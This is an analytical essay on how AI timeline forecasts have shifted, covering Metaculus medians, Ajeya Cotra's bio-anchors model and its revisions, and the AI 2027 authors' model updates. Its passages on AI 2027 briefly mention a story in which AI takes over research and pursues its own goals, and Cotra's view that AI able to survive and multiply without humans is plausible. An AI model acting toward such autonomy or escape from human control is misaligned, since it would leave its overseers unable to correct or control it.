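New evidence is the most natural explanation for the fall in late 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with results from the previous 18 months. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94 per cent by September. Many Metaculus forecasters were probably surprised by the same results, though only the timing supports this. Their October medians may already be out of date, since Lifland and colleagues shortened their timelines sharply in November.

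Evidence explains the previous year less well. AI was beating most forecasts then too, yet the median for weakly general AI kept moving later. Newcomers don't seem to be the reason. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,674 forecasters in August 2025 and still only about 1,700 in June 2026. Over those months, the probability of arrival by June 2028 fell by about nine percentage points, judging by the published quartiles. If every forecaster counted equally, that few newcomers could have lowered it by at most a few percentage points. But if recent forecasts are given more weight, a small group of active users, new or not, could have caused most of the change.

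Forecasts over longer periods can depend a great deal on who takes part. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters (people with an excellent record on other questions) gave a median of 2060 for "advanced AI", and experts gave 2046. Metaculus users put weakly general AI at 2028 in October 2022. These forecasts are for different events, but they also come from different groups of people, and Metaculus users choose which questions to answer.

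The exact wording is probably a large part of why the forecast date for the easier milestone kept moving later. A system that solves 94 per cent of FrontierMath should have no trouble with school mathematics. But developers train their models on vast amounts of text, which could easily include more than ten SAT exams, and they have little commercial reason to test a model on an Atari game from the 1980s. The question requires a demonstration or a credible statement from the developers that their system could pass. Forecasters therefore have to predict what AI can do, whether any developer will provide that evidence, and how a panel would rule.

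The October 2026 copy contains a sign of this. Its lower quartile for weakly general AI was 23 September 2026, a month before the date of the copy, so the crowd gave a 25 per cent chance to dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may not have updated their curves. Others may think that a qualifying system already exists but has not yet been recognised. That would be reasonable, because the official date would be when the system's developers first described it publicly.

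In the same copy, the median wait between weakly general AI and the first superintelligent AI was 28 months. Adding that to September 2027 puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Medians don't add exactly, and only 357 people had answered the question about the wait, against about 1,900 for general AI. Even so, this order is odd unless forecasters expect superintelligence to arrive before an AI can complete the model Ferrari task.

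The crowd's median can also move much further than any plausible news would justify. One Metaculus question was about when AI or something else would bring transformative economic growth. A commenter on *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread* quoted a 25 per cent chance by 2058, 50 per cent by 2093 and 75 per cent by 2165. According to another comment, the median had jumped to 2189 within a week.

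A long, flat tail makes it easy for a median to move by decades, but it doesn't fully explain a jump of 96 years. The probability by 2189 fell from more than 75 per cent to 50 per cent. The comment gives no reason for the jump, and it is hard to imagine a week's news that would justify it. A change in who was forecasting, in the wording or in how the site processed the curves seems more likely than new evidence about economic growth.

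## Ajeya Cotra's forecasts since 2020

Ajeya Cotra has published her own forecasts several times since 2020, usually with her reasons. Her changes are therefore easier to understand than those in the Metaculus median, which can move without anyone explaining why. In 2020 she gave transformative AI (TAI) a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, and her median year was about 2050. By 2022 her median was about 2040.

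### A date from the brain's computation

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which Snodin drew on a year later, asks how much computation it would take to train a transformative model and when somebody could afford that much. She assumed that the model would do roughly as much computation per second as a human brain. From the way existing models improved with size, she estimated how many examples a model that big would need to learn from. She also had to estimate the "horizon length", which is how much experience the model needs before it gets feedback on one example. This is about a second for predicting the next word, but could be months for running a company. Multiplying the three gives the cost of training:

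training computation = computation per second × number of examples × seconds per example.

In round numbers, if a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second and training takes 10¹³ examples of one second each, the total is 10²⁸ operations. That is about 100,000 times what it took to train GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020. If each example took a million seconds (about 12 days), the total would be a million times higher. Cotra was very unsure about this, so she took a weighted average of several estimates, including one based on all the computation animal brains have done over the course of evolution.

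She then projected how fast spending would rise, computation would get cheaper and algorithms would improve. From this she estimated that the probability that somebody could afford to train a transformative model was 10 per cent by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. These estimates don't include the time needed to build the model once it is affordable, or events that might halt AI research. One reader later pointed out that if regulation delayed AI by 20 years, forecasts of this kind would have left out one of the most important factors.

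Cotra said the results were close to what she believed overall, but that "on different days and with different framings I'd have given meaningfully different numbers".

### From 2050 to 2040

In 2022 Cotra gave transformative AI about a 15 per cent chance of arriving by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036, 50 per cent by 2040 and 60 per cent by 2050. She included 2036 because Karnofsky's 2016 forecast had covered the next 20 years.

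Cotra expressed the change for 2036 as a ratio of odds:

(0.35 / 0.65) ÷ (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3.

Cotra's odds that TAI arrives by 2036 roughly tripled, which implies that what she had seen and thought since 2020 was about three times as likely if TAI arrives by then as if it doesn't. Her odds for 2050 rose by a factor of only 1.5, from even to 60:40. The factors differ because most of the change was in the near future. Her probability of arrival by 2036 rose by 20 percentage points, with 10 coming from the years between 2036 and 2050 and 10 from "after 2050 or never".

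The rise from 15 to 35 per cent is a factor of 2.3. By the rule described earlier, Cotra could consistently have given a rise of that size up to a 43 per cent chance in 2020, so its size alone isn't evidence that she had reasoned badly.

### Mostly second thoughts

Cotra listed her reasons for shortening her timeline, roughly in order of importance. The second column classifies them by the three causes of drift.

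| Cotra's reason, in her order | Cause |
|---|---|
| AI that automates AI research would be enough to bring about TAI | Lower bar |
| Such AI wouldn't have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do | Reflection |
| A language model scaled up to about the size of a brain might be enough | Reflection |
| More investment, and AI itself, could speed up research | Reflection |
| Deep learning had kept improving with scale | New evidence |
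| AI had beaten forecasts on some benchmarks | New evidence |
| Computation in 2020 was almost ten times cheaper than she had assumed | Corrected error |

Cotra changed her forecast mostly because she rethought the question, often after talking with other researchers. New evidence comes only fifth and sixth among her reasons. She had already given an 80 per cent chance that scaling up the methods of 2020 would work, so two more years of success made her only modestly more confident.

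In 2020 Cotra had imagined that a transformative model would need to do almost everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022 she had lowered the bar. She thought it would be enough to automate most machine learning work, because the resulting AI researchers could then build the AI scientists. For example, if people would need ten years to develop an AI scientist, AI researchers that made the field ten times faster could do it in one.

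Cotra kept the same definition of TAI but changed her mind about the weakest AI that could cause it, so her forecast changed partly through reflection. However, her 2020 and 2022 medians are based on different kinds of AI, and someone comparing only the two median dates wouldn't know that.

One reader objected that this reasoning treats human labour as the main limit on AI research. The reader thought computing power was often the limit, since the benchmark results that had surprised forecasters came from fairly simple methods and enormous amounts of computation. Replacing researchers with AI wouldn't make the computers faster. If the reader is right, a tenfold speed-up is much too optimistic, and Cotra's most important reason is weaker than she thought.

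Cotra also saw reasons to forecast a later date. She was surprised that companies hadn't found more commercial uses for language models. Hoffmann and colleagues had shown in 2022 that making the best use of a given amount of computation takes more training data, relative to a model's size, than researchers had believed. This suggested a later date to Cotra because she had based the model's size on the brain and then calculated how much data it would need.

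A reader found this odd, since a more efficient way to train models should only make AI come sooner. Another explained that the finding raises the compute needed for TAI if one assumes TAI requires a model of a certain size trained in the best way, but lowers it if one assumes TAI requires a certain level of performance. The first reader accepted the logic but doubted that anyone should fix the size. That doubt seems right, since nobody knows that a transformative model must be as big as a brain.

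Cotra also described pressures on her that were unrelated to evidence. She had an incentive to revise her forecast slowly, because a large revision might make her look unreasonable for having held her earlier view. But most of her friends expected TAI soon, and she kept hearing that her timeline was too long and almost never that it was too short. She also spent most of her time imagining worlds where AI develops quickly, and the experiments on scenarios suggest that this can make a person think such worlds are more likely without new evidence.

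The ten-year change in her median had little effect on what she did. Her career plans looked about as good or better with the shorter timeline, and the constraint on Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk was the time needed to find and assess grants. The main change she expected was to be more forceful when trying to recruit people.

### Readers check the curve

Cotra's 2022 numbers imply a probability that TAI arrives in each period, and readers soon noticed that the pattern was uneven. The table includes the 10 per cent chance by 2026 that she gave elsewhere in the same update. The last column shows the average yearly chance that TAI arrives, if it hasn't already.

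| Period | Probability added | Points per year | Yearly chance if not yet arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2026 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.6% |
| 2026–2030 | 5 | 1.25 | 1.4% |
| 2030–2036 | 20 | 3.3 | 4.4% |
| 2036–2040 | 15 | 3.75 | 6.3% |
| 2040–2050 | 10 | 1 | 2.2% |

One reader questioned why the probability added each year drops after 2040, from 3.75 percentage points to 1. If TAI hasn't arrived by 2040, Cotra's figures imply a 20 per cent chance that it will arrive in the following decade (10 of the remaining 50 points). The reader expected to give a much higher probability in that situation.

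Cotra replied that a period of high probability followed by a lower one might be reasonable. Companies were rapidly increasing their spending on training, which was easy while the sums were small. If TAI hadn't come by the 2040s or 2050s, they would be spending tens of billions of dollars and would struggle to keep increasing spending so quickly. Progress would slow, and so would the growth in the probability of TAI. She wasn't sure exactly how this would work out.

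The reader agreed that spending growth would slow at some point, but said Cotra would need to be confident it would happen around 2040 to justify such a sharp drop. Someone who thinks it could happen at any time between, say, 2030 and 2055 should average over those possibilities, which would give a smoother curve. The reader's argument is better, because Cotra's reply explains why the yearly chance should fall eventually but not why it should fall by almost two thirds at a particular date.

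The dip between 2026 and 2030 is harder to defend. Several readers found it strange that Cotra gave 10 per cent to the first four years and only 5 per cent to the next four. One suggested that growth in computing might reach its limits before 2026, which could justify an early peak. Others proposed either moving the 10 per cent from 2026 to 2028 or lowering the probability for 2026 to 5 per cent. Either change would make the yearly figures rise steadily until 2040.

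Cotra conceded that a 10 per cent chance of TAI by 2026 looked a bit high. She was tempted to move the date to 2027 or 2028, but said such intuitions were likely to change from day to day. One reader worried that smoothing the curve would lose something if she really did feel that 10 per cent was right for 2026. A check like this can show that two stated probabilities fit together badly, but not which of them is wrong.

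### Four years, thirteen or forty

In November 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, brought together Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil for a three-hour written dialogue. Kokotajlo then worked at OpenAI and Erdil at Epoch AI. Each had spent at least hundreds of hours studying AI timelines. Habryka asked when AI would be able to replace 99 per cent of the fully remote jobs that existed then. Kokotajlo's median was 4 years away (roughly 2027), Cotra's was 13 (roughly 2036) and Erdil's was 40 (roughly 2063).

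Hundreds of hours of study had therefore not brought them to the same answer, even on a fairly precise question, but they could say where they disagreed.

Cotra and Kokotajlo used the same basic forecasting model but disagreed about, among other things, the cost of training AI to do long tasks. Kokotajlo thought a company could train a model mostly on short examples and add a few long ones at the end, suggesting 100 trillion short examples and 100 million tasks lasting a million seconds each. If a short example takes about a second, each part totals 10¹⁴ seconds, so adding the long tasks would only double the cost. If all 100 trillion examples lasted a million seconds, training would cost a million times as much as training on the short examples alone. Cotra had moved towards Kokotajlo's position since 2020, and counted him among a few people whose views in 2020 had been more accurate than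 hers.

Cotra still expected more difficulties than Kokotajlo did. She pointed out that language models were easy to mislead and poor at learning new things from the text in front of them, and that useful products had arrived about two years later than she had imagined. Kokotajlo admitted that he had also expected companies to move faster. He thought their slower pace would delay TAI by a few years without greatly changing how much computation it needed.

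They also disagreed about whether TAI would arrive before companies could no longer get much more computing power just by spending more. After that point, growth in computing power would depend on how quickly the chip industry could expand. Kokotajlo thought TAI would probably arrive before then, while Cotra thought it would probably arrive later, which made her distribution wider.

Erdil disagreed with Cotra about how far to trust the model. He gave a 50 per cent chance that he would look back in 30 years and find that the approach had captured most of what mattered. If he had been sure of that, he would have given about the same date as Cotra. If the approach was wrong, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

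Erdil's median of 40 years therefore falls between two very different possibilities. He gave half the weight to a curve like Cotra's, which implies at least a 25 per cent chance of arrival within 13 years. The median alone does not show how seriously he took an early date. If Cotra's curve reached 85 per cent after 40 years, the other half of his forecast would need to reach only 15 per cent by then for his overall median to be 40 years.

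Erdil was also wary of arguments that lead to extraordinary conclusions, such as a thousandfold rise in humanity's energy use within 10 or 20 years. He said one could tell a convincing story either way, and he didn't trust his ability to judge between them. Kokotajlo replied that models and debates were better guides to the truth than how strange a conclusion sounded. He also rejected Erdil's appeal to the rule that everything takes longer than expected, arguing that nobody would halve the slope of a well-established trend for that reason.

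Cotra thought 50 per cent was too low a probability for the idea that more computation leads to AGI, because the idea covers so many routes, from agents built on language models to a simulation of evolution. She also thought recent progress should have made Erdil considerably more confident in it. His caution has some merit, since an error in the model would affect all the dates it produces. But that caution doesn't determine how long AGI should take if the model is wrong, and Erdil acknowledged that he had to choose a typical timescale for that case himself.

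All three agreed that they would substantially shorten their timelines if they saw AI that could transfer what it had learned, for example by training on one type of video game and then quickly picking up another.

### Where the three have moved

Erdil's more recent median of 2045, for full automation of remote work, is about 18 years earlier than his 2023 answer, although the event is slightly harder. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for a narrower milestone, AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their timelines slightly again. Mid 2028 is still later than the 2027 Kokotajlo gave in 2023 for automating nearly all remote jobs. The three forecasters seem to be closer together than they were,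 because Cotra and Erdil have moved earlier and Kokotajlo somewhat later, but the changes in definition make it hard to say by how much.

In a later exchange with Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Cotra implied a 25 per cent chance by 2028 and a 50 per cent chance by 2031 or 2032 of a milestone weaker than TAI. Her 2020 model had given TAI about a 5 per cent chance by 2028 and about a 10 per cent chance by 2031 or 2032. The later probabilities are about five times as high, partly because the milestone is easier to reach.

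Cotra, who now works at METR, has since replaced TAI with narrower milestones. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she argues that once people expect powerful AI within a few years, changing how it is defined can easily double or triple their median estimate of the wait. She distinguishes three stages in the automation of a field. At "adequacy", AI can make some progress without any humans. At "parity", removing the AI would slow progress more than removing all the humans would. At "supremacy", removing the humans would speed progress up. She expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within another year, which makes the wait for supremacy more than twice the wait for adequacy.

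Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives her medians for two of these milestones: early 2030 for parity in AI research, and mid 2032 for parity in AI production, which includes making the chips and running the power plants. If parity in AI production is roughly as large a change as TAI, her median has moved from about 30 years away in 2020 to 18 in 2022 and 6 in 2026.

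The two dates are about two and a half years apart, but her median wait between the milestones may be shorter. Redwood Research explains that each stage has some chance of taking a very long time, so the median date for finishing several stages is later than the sum of their typical waits would suggest. Greenblatt's medians for two similar milestones are about 3.5 years apart, but he expects a wait of about 1.75 years if the first arrives before 2035.

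Her short-term forecasts can be checked. She came third out of 421 people in a contest reported in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, although she overestimated most benchmark scores and badly underestimated AI companies' revenue. In January 2026, she predicted that by December the longest software tasks AI could complete half the time would take a human expert about 24 hours. She gave an 80 per cent chance that this figure would be under about 40 hours.

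In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026), Cotra withdrew this forecast in early March. An AI model released in February had already reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66, and she now guessed that the figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. She kept her 10 per cent chance that AI research would be almost fully automated in 2026, although her view of that estimate had shifted. Other forecasters had told her in January that it seemed high, and by March she thought it was about right again.

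Her latest statement, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), scores ten of her January predictions as of 13 August. She had given AI an 80 per cent chance of managing five tasks by December and a 20 per cent chance of managing five harder ones. AI had already finished a Pokémon game and got a perfect score at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It had also proved new results in mathematics, though she wasn't sure it could write them up as a publishable paper. It was nowhere near being able to organise a wedding for 100 guests.

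Overall, Cotra judged that AI was reaching her milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than she had predicted. She didn't think this should automatically raise her probability of the most extreme outcomes, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. But she wrote that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, could still happen in 2026. In January she had also suggested in *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) that AI able to survive and multiply without humans was plausible within 5 to 10 years.

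### Which inputs were wrong

Scott Alexander concluded in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that Cotra was right about most of the difficult things in her 2020 report but arrived at a date that now looks about 20 years too late.

More computation drove progress, as Cotra had assumed. Her projections for spending and the price of computation were close to what happened, although by 2022 she had found that her starting price for 2020 was wrong. The strange range of estimates for how much computation TAI would need had little effect on her forecast date, because the highest and lowest nearly cancelled out. Keeping only the most plausible estimate barely changes the date.

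Cotra's main error was to underestimate algorithmic progress, meaning improvements that let developers get the same performance from less computation. She assumed efficiency would grow about 30 per cent a year. In a 2025 review, John Crox used Epoch AI figures to put the growth at about 200 per cent, which means the same performance took a third as much computation each year as the year before. Total "effective" computation, which combines hardware and algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of that error. Most of the rest came from faster-than-expected growth in real computation, partly because companies trained their models for longer.

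Small differences in yearly growth compound. If TAI needs a trillion times more effective computation than was available at the start, growth of 3.6 times a year reaches that level in about 22 years, and growth of 10.7 times a year in about 12. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Tom Davidson's later version of the model, the median moved from 2043 to 2030.

Cotra's report shows how the mistake happened. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main parts. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, had halved about every 16 months. Cotra suspected that progress towards TAI would be slower, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built, so she settled on a halving time of about two and a half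 years.

Using the 16-month figure unchanged would have given growth of about 68 per cent a year, which would have closed less than a third of the gap on a logarithmic scale. Her adjustment made the estimate worse, but most of the error was already in the source. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on difficult tasks than on easy ones such as matching AlexNet, for which researchers had already found most of the improvements.

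More research on this one input or a wider range could have helped, but more reflection on the same paper might not have. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, criticised the model as overconfident because it used single values for such uncertain quantities. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to timelines as short as today's typical median.

TAI hasn't arrived, so Alexander judges the forecast date against what forecasters now expect, and they could be wrong too. His case about algorithmic progress is stronger because there he compares a forecast growth rate with a measured one.

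### Does the guess come first?

Some critics think a model like Cotra's only justifies a date its user already believed. One forecaster recalled going through her spreadsheet, changing each input to what he thought was right, and getting a median of about 2030. A critic asked why, if the same method could give either 2030 or 2050, people didn't admit that they started with an intuition and then chose inputs to match. The forecaster replied that playing with the model had instead changed his intuition.

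Outsiders can't check that, and people are not always good judges of what changed their minds. The two dates do show that the model can't settle the question without good inputs. The blogger Nostalgebraist similarly argued that such a complicated model could depend on one or two assumptions. He mainly worried about whether computer hardware would keep getting cheaper, but he also mentioned that little evidence supported the figure for algorithmic progress.

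Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, had a different objection. He expected a new approach to AI to make the calculation irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten finds no such change as of 2026. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find something better first, so the date should be earlier either way. That conclusion looks more accurate than Cotra's median, though existing methods progressed faster than she expected and nobody has needed a new approach.

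Other people can find out which part of a model was wrong, which they can't do with a gut estimate. Cotra had written down a growth rate for algorithms, so Crox could replace it with a measured one, see how far the date moved, and trace most of the error to that number. This would have been impossible if she had published only "2050".

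## The AI 2027 authors: likeliest year, median year and repeated revisions

Cotra has revised her forecast every year or two. *AI 2027* now revises its forecast every few months, and publishes both its model's dates and its authors' reasons for departing from them. When the authors announced a later forecast at the end of 2025, several newspapers still misreported the change. The authors say these reports compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a median year in the new one.

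### How 2027 stopped being the median

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a story about the near future, in April 2025. Kokotajlo founded the group after leaving OpenAI in mid-2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In the story, AI takes over all the programming at a leading company in early 2027, and within about a year it is far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

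Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explained the choice of year in a podcast interview, AXRP's *50* (2026). When he and Kokotajlo began the first draft in early 2024, the story's dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median. Kokotajlo's median was later by the time they published, but everyone on the team still thought 2027 was the most likely year or close to it. Moving the events to 2028 or 2029 would have meant a lot of rewriting, so they kept the dates.

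According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031 when AI 2027 was published. Here AGI means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Lifland therefore helped write a story in which AGI arrives about four years before his own median.

A story doesn't summarise a forecast well in other ways either. Lifland pointed out that if some dramatic event has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, a story that always follows the likeliest path will never include it. Yet over three years the chance of at least one such event is

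1 − 0.97³⁶ ≈ 67%.

The authors tried to make the story eventful enough to be realistic, knowing most of its details were unlikely. Lifland recalled giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the particular goals that the AI systems have in the story.

### An old mode and a new median

On 31 December 2025, AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model with later dates. Newspapers reported this as a delay to the predicted end of humanity. The group objected that the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror had implied that the authors were once confident of a milestone in 2027. It also objected that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror had compared the most likely year in the old forecast with a result from the new model.

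The model gave that result with every input set to its median. Such a result can differ from the median of thousands of runs with varying inputs, and this one was neither man's median forecast. The group's website also used Lifland's inputs by default, but the articles presented the result as Kokotajlo's view.

By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved about two and a half years later, from 2028 to December 2030. Ord read the likeliest year on Kokotajlo's early 2026 chart as 2028, so it had moved only about one year if it was 2027 when the story came out. Comparing the January 2026 median with the story's 2027 suggests a delay of about three and a half years, which is larger than either change.

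The authors accepted some of the blame because they hadn't prominently displayed their old medians or new most likely year. They changed the website's default and added a paragraph about their uncertainty to the foreword of *AI 2027*. They also contacted each publication. One author wrote in the comments on the *Clarifying* post that only one publication had replied, and that it denied anything was wrong.

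The table sets out the two men's forecasts.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Statistic | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | AGI | median (inferred) | about 2070 | – |
| Early 2020 | AGI | median (inferred) | about 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | "point of no return" | median | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | AGI (TAI for Lifland) | median | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | AGI | median | – | 2050 |
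| December 2022 | AGI | median | 2027 | – |
| January 2024 | AGI | median | 2027 | 2038 |
| Winter 2024–25 | AGI | median | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | story's events | likeliest year | about 2027 | about 2027 |
| April 2025 | AGI | median | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | AGI | median | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | median | 2030 | 2035 |
| December 2025 | automated coder | median | late 2029 | early or mid 2032 |
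| January 2026 | AGI | median | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| Early 2026 | AGI | likeliest year | 2028 | – |
| April 2026 | automated coder | median | mid 2028 | mid 2030 |
| April 2026 | AGI | median | about mid 2029 | about mid 2033 |
| April 2026 | AGI | likeliest year | 2027 | – |
| August 2026 | AGI | median | November 2028 | – |
| August 2026 | AGI | likeliest year | 2028 | – |

An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep over its human programmers. Lifland guessed the first two medians from probabilities that Kokotajlo had given for 2040. The AGI medians for April 2026 are the January medians minus 1.5 years, because the group said they had moved by about that much. The last three rows for Kokotajlo rely on a reader's description of his charts, posted in a comment on AI Futures Project's August update.

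If the reader was right, Kokotajlo's median moved about half a year earlier between April and August while his mode moved a year later, so a newspaper could have reported the revision as either an earlier or a later forecast. Both shifts were possible because he had concentrated more probability in 2028. He gave AGI a 23 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, down from 25 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance by November 2028, which puts at least 27 percentage points in 2028 alone.

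Lifland says he has forgotten exactly why he made his early revisions, which moved his median from 2050 to 2038 and then to 2035. He thinks he made the second at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner, a pressure Cotra had also described.

### From a model's date to a person's forecast

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) starts from METR's measurements of how long a programming task AI can complete. Someone has to guess how long a task an automated coder would need to manage. If the length keeps doubling at a constant rate, the time left is

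t = d × log₂(H / h),

where d is the doubling time, h is the length AI can manage now and H is the length required. The model also allows for slower growth in computing power and staff, for AI speeding up its own development, and for doublings that get shorter as AI improves. It then estimates how quickly AI would go from automating programming to AGI and superintelligence.

Lifland doesn't adopt the results as his own forecast. This is how he changed them in December 2025:

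| Forecast | Model with Lifland's inputs | Lifland's own view |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder, median | late 2030 | mid 2032 |
| Automated coder, 90 per cent chance by | 2062 | 2085 |
| AGI, median | about mid 2036 | January 2035 |
| Superintelligence within 1 year of automated coder | 26% | 30% |
| Superintelligence within 3 years of automated coder | 43% | 60% |

Lifland moved the forecast date for the automated coder about 1.5 years later, mainly because he expected the model to contain mistakes and leave out things that would slow progress. In particular, the model assumes that the supply of training data improves in step with algorithms, but he guessed that data shortages would cause some delay.

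He moved the AGI date about 1.5 years earlier because he thought the model's second stage was too slow, since the model doesn't include AI automating chip design and production or the rest of the economy. Together, his two changes shrink the gap between the medians from about 5.5 years to 2.5.

Lifland supported the first adjustment by pointing to the group's previous model, which gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the automated coder. He had said 2030, and he now thought 2030 looked more accurate. But neither date had arrived, so he was judging the old model by the new one. In April 2026 the new model gave June 2028 for the automated coder with Kokotajlo's inputs, which makes the old result look less obviously wrong. Expecting errors in a complicated model is sensible, but this example isn't yet evidence that Lifland's corrections improve the forecast.

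Kokotajlo handled the same model differently. It gave later dates than his intuition did, and he decided that his intuition was probably wrong. He kept the model's median but widened the distribution at both ends, giving a 9 per cent chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6 per cent chance of no AGI even by 2050.

He also mentioned private information that made him expect to move his forecast earlier within a few months. If he expected his probability of AGI by some date to rise on average, then by the rule of probability described above, he should have raised it at once.

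### Later in 2025, mostly because of the model

Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. He attributed this mainly to an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic that AI could do well on benchmarks while lacking abilities needed for real work. He said he probably found it convincing because AI companies were getting less from training bigger models. Later in the year he thought events were moving more slowly than in *AI 2027*, and by November he said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though".

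For Lifland, much of the change came from repairing the model. With his inputs set to their medians, the simpler version of the old model gave January 2027 for a superhuman coder, while the new one gave December 2031. AI Futures Project broke down the five-year difference:

- About two years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before it could automate programming.
- About one year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
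- About one year came from including the computing power that experiments need.
- About one year came from new estimates of other inputs, mostly to do with task length.

Only 0.6 years of the total came from slower measured progress on task length than the old model had predicted. The largest item included a programming error and an assumption the authors hadn't noticed making, that software improvements would never get harder to find. They wrote that better modelling had changed their views more than new evidence had.

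Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 to 2035 between April and November 2025. His median for AI coding ability moved less than the model's did, from 2030 for the superhuman coder to about 2032 for the slightly easier automated coder. He had distrusted the old model enough to forecast a later date than it gave, so correcting it changed his forecast less.

### Earlier in 2026, mostly because of the data

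In April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project cited new measurements and changes of judgement. METR had released a revised set of tasks, and three recent AI models had continued the fast growth seen since 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. They made these cuts largely in response to data, although they had also reanalysed older results.

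Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the task length an automated coder would need to handle, at an 80 per cent success rate, from three years to one. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model released that February, had impressed him. Its performance was new evidence, but the new figure was still a judgement because no measurement shows what task length is enough to replace a programming team.

By a rough estimate, at least two thirds of Kokotajlo's change seems to have come from the faster doubling time. Going from 5.5 months per doubling to 4 shortens the wait by about a quarter, which is about a year, since late 2029 was then almost four years away. Cutting the required length to a third removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings, which would take a little over six months at a constant pace. The actual reduction was probably nearer three months, because doublings get shorter in the model.

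The required length explains much more of his disagreement with Lifland. AI Futures Project published a breakdown by Lifland, who started with Kokotajlo's inputs and replaced them one at a time:

| Inputs | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | June 2028 |
| With Lifland's doubling time (4.5 months) | October 2028 |
| With Lifland's required length as well (125 years, not 1) | December 2029 |
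| All of Lifland's | November 2029 |

Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed fairly closely about how fast AI was improving, but their guesses about how capable it would need to become differed by a factor of 125. Lifland thought Kokotajlo was willing to accept less reliable AI. They also counted work differently when many people do one task in parallel. Lifland said the biggest remaining difference outside the model was one of "vibes". Kokotajlo felt that progress in programming would lead to an automated coder in 2027 or 2028, and Lifland didn't.

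### Slightly earlier in August, with new methods

By August the group was dissatisfied with relying on task length, partly because nobody knew what length to require. Lifland and colleagues added two methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on "coding uplift", which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it. The level to require is more obvious for uplift than for task length. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate.

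Kokotajlo estimated that AI currently made programmers twice as fast, an uplift of 2, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. He also estimated that uplift minus one doubled every 5 months. Growing from 1 to 19 would then take 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the automated coder around May 2028.

The date depends heavily on the starting figure for uplift. In an internal survey, Anthropic's employees gave an average of 4, which would move the date to about September 2027. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who relied on AI were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.04 would move the date to about spring 2030.

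All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be slightly more confident. The agreement is weak confirmation, because the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the methods share projections of how fast computing power will grow. The group acknowledged that it might have chosen inputs that confirmed its existing views. It tried to choose them before looking at the results, but Lifland had already seen those of the simple uplift model.

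Kokotajlo also used *AI 2027* as a forecasting tool. The group estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90 per cent of the story's pace. At 75 per cent of that pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid 2027, so he moved his date one month earlier. Brendan Halstead, publishing his own forecast for the first time, thought the model was too confident. He lowered its 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent, and its chance by January 2035 from nearly 90 per cent to 80 per cent.

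The overall change since April was small, but part of it may have come from a new definition. The authors realised they had never agreed whether their forecasts should allow for governments slowing AI down. From August, they forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible. An author who had been allowing for a slowdown would now give an earlier date even if their view of the technology hadn't changed.

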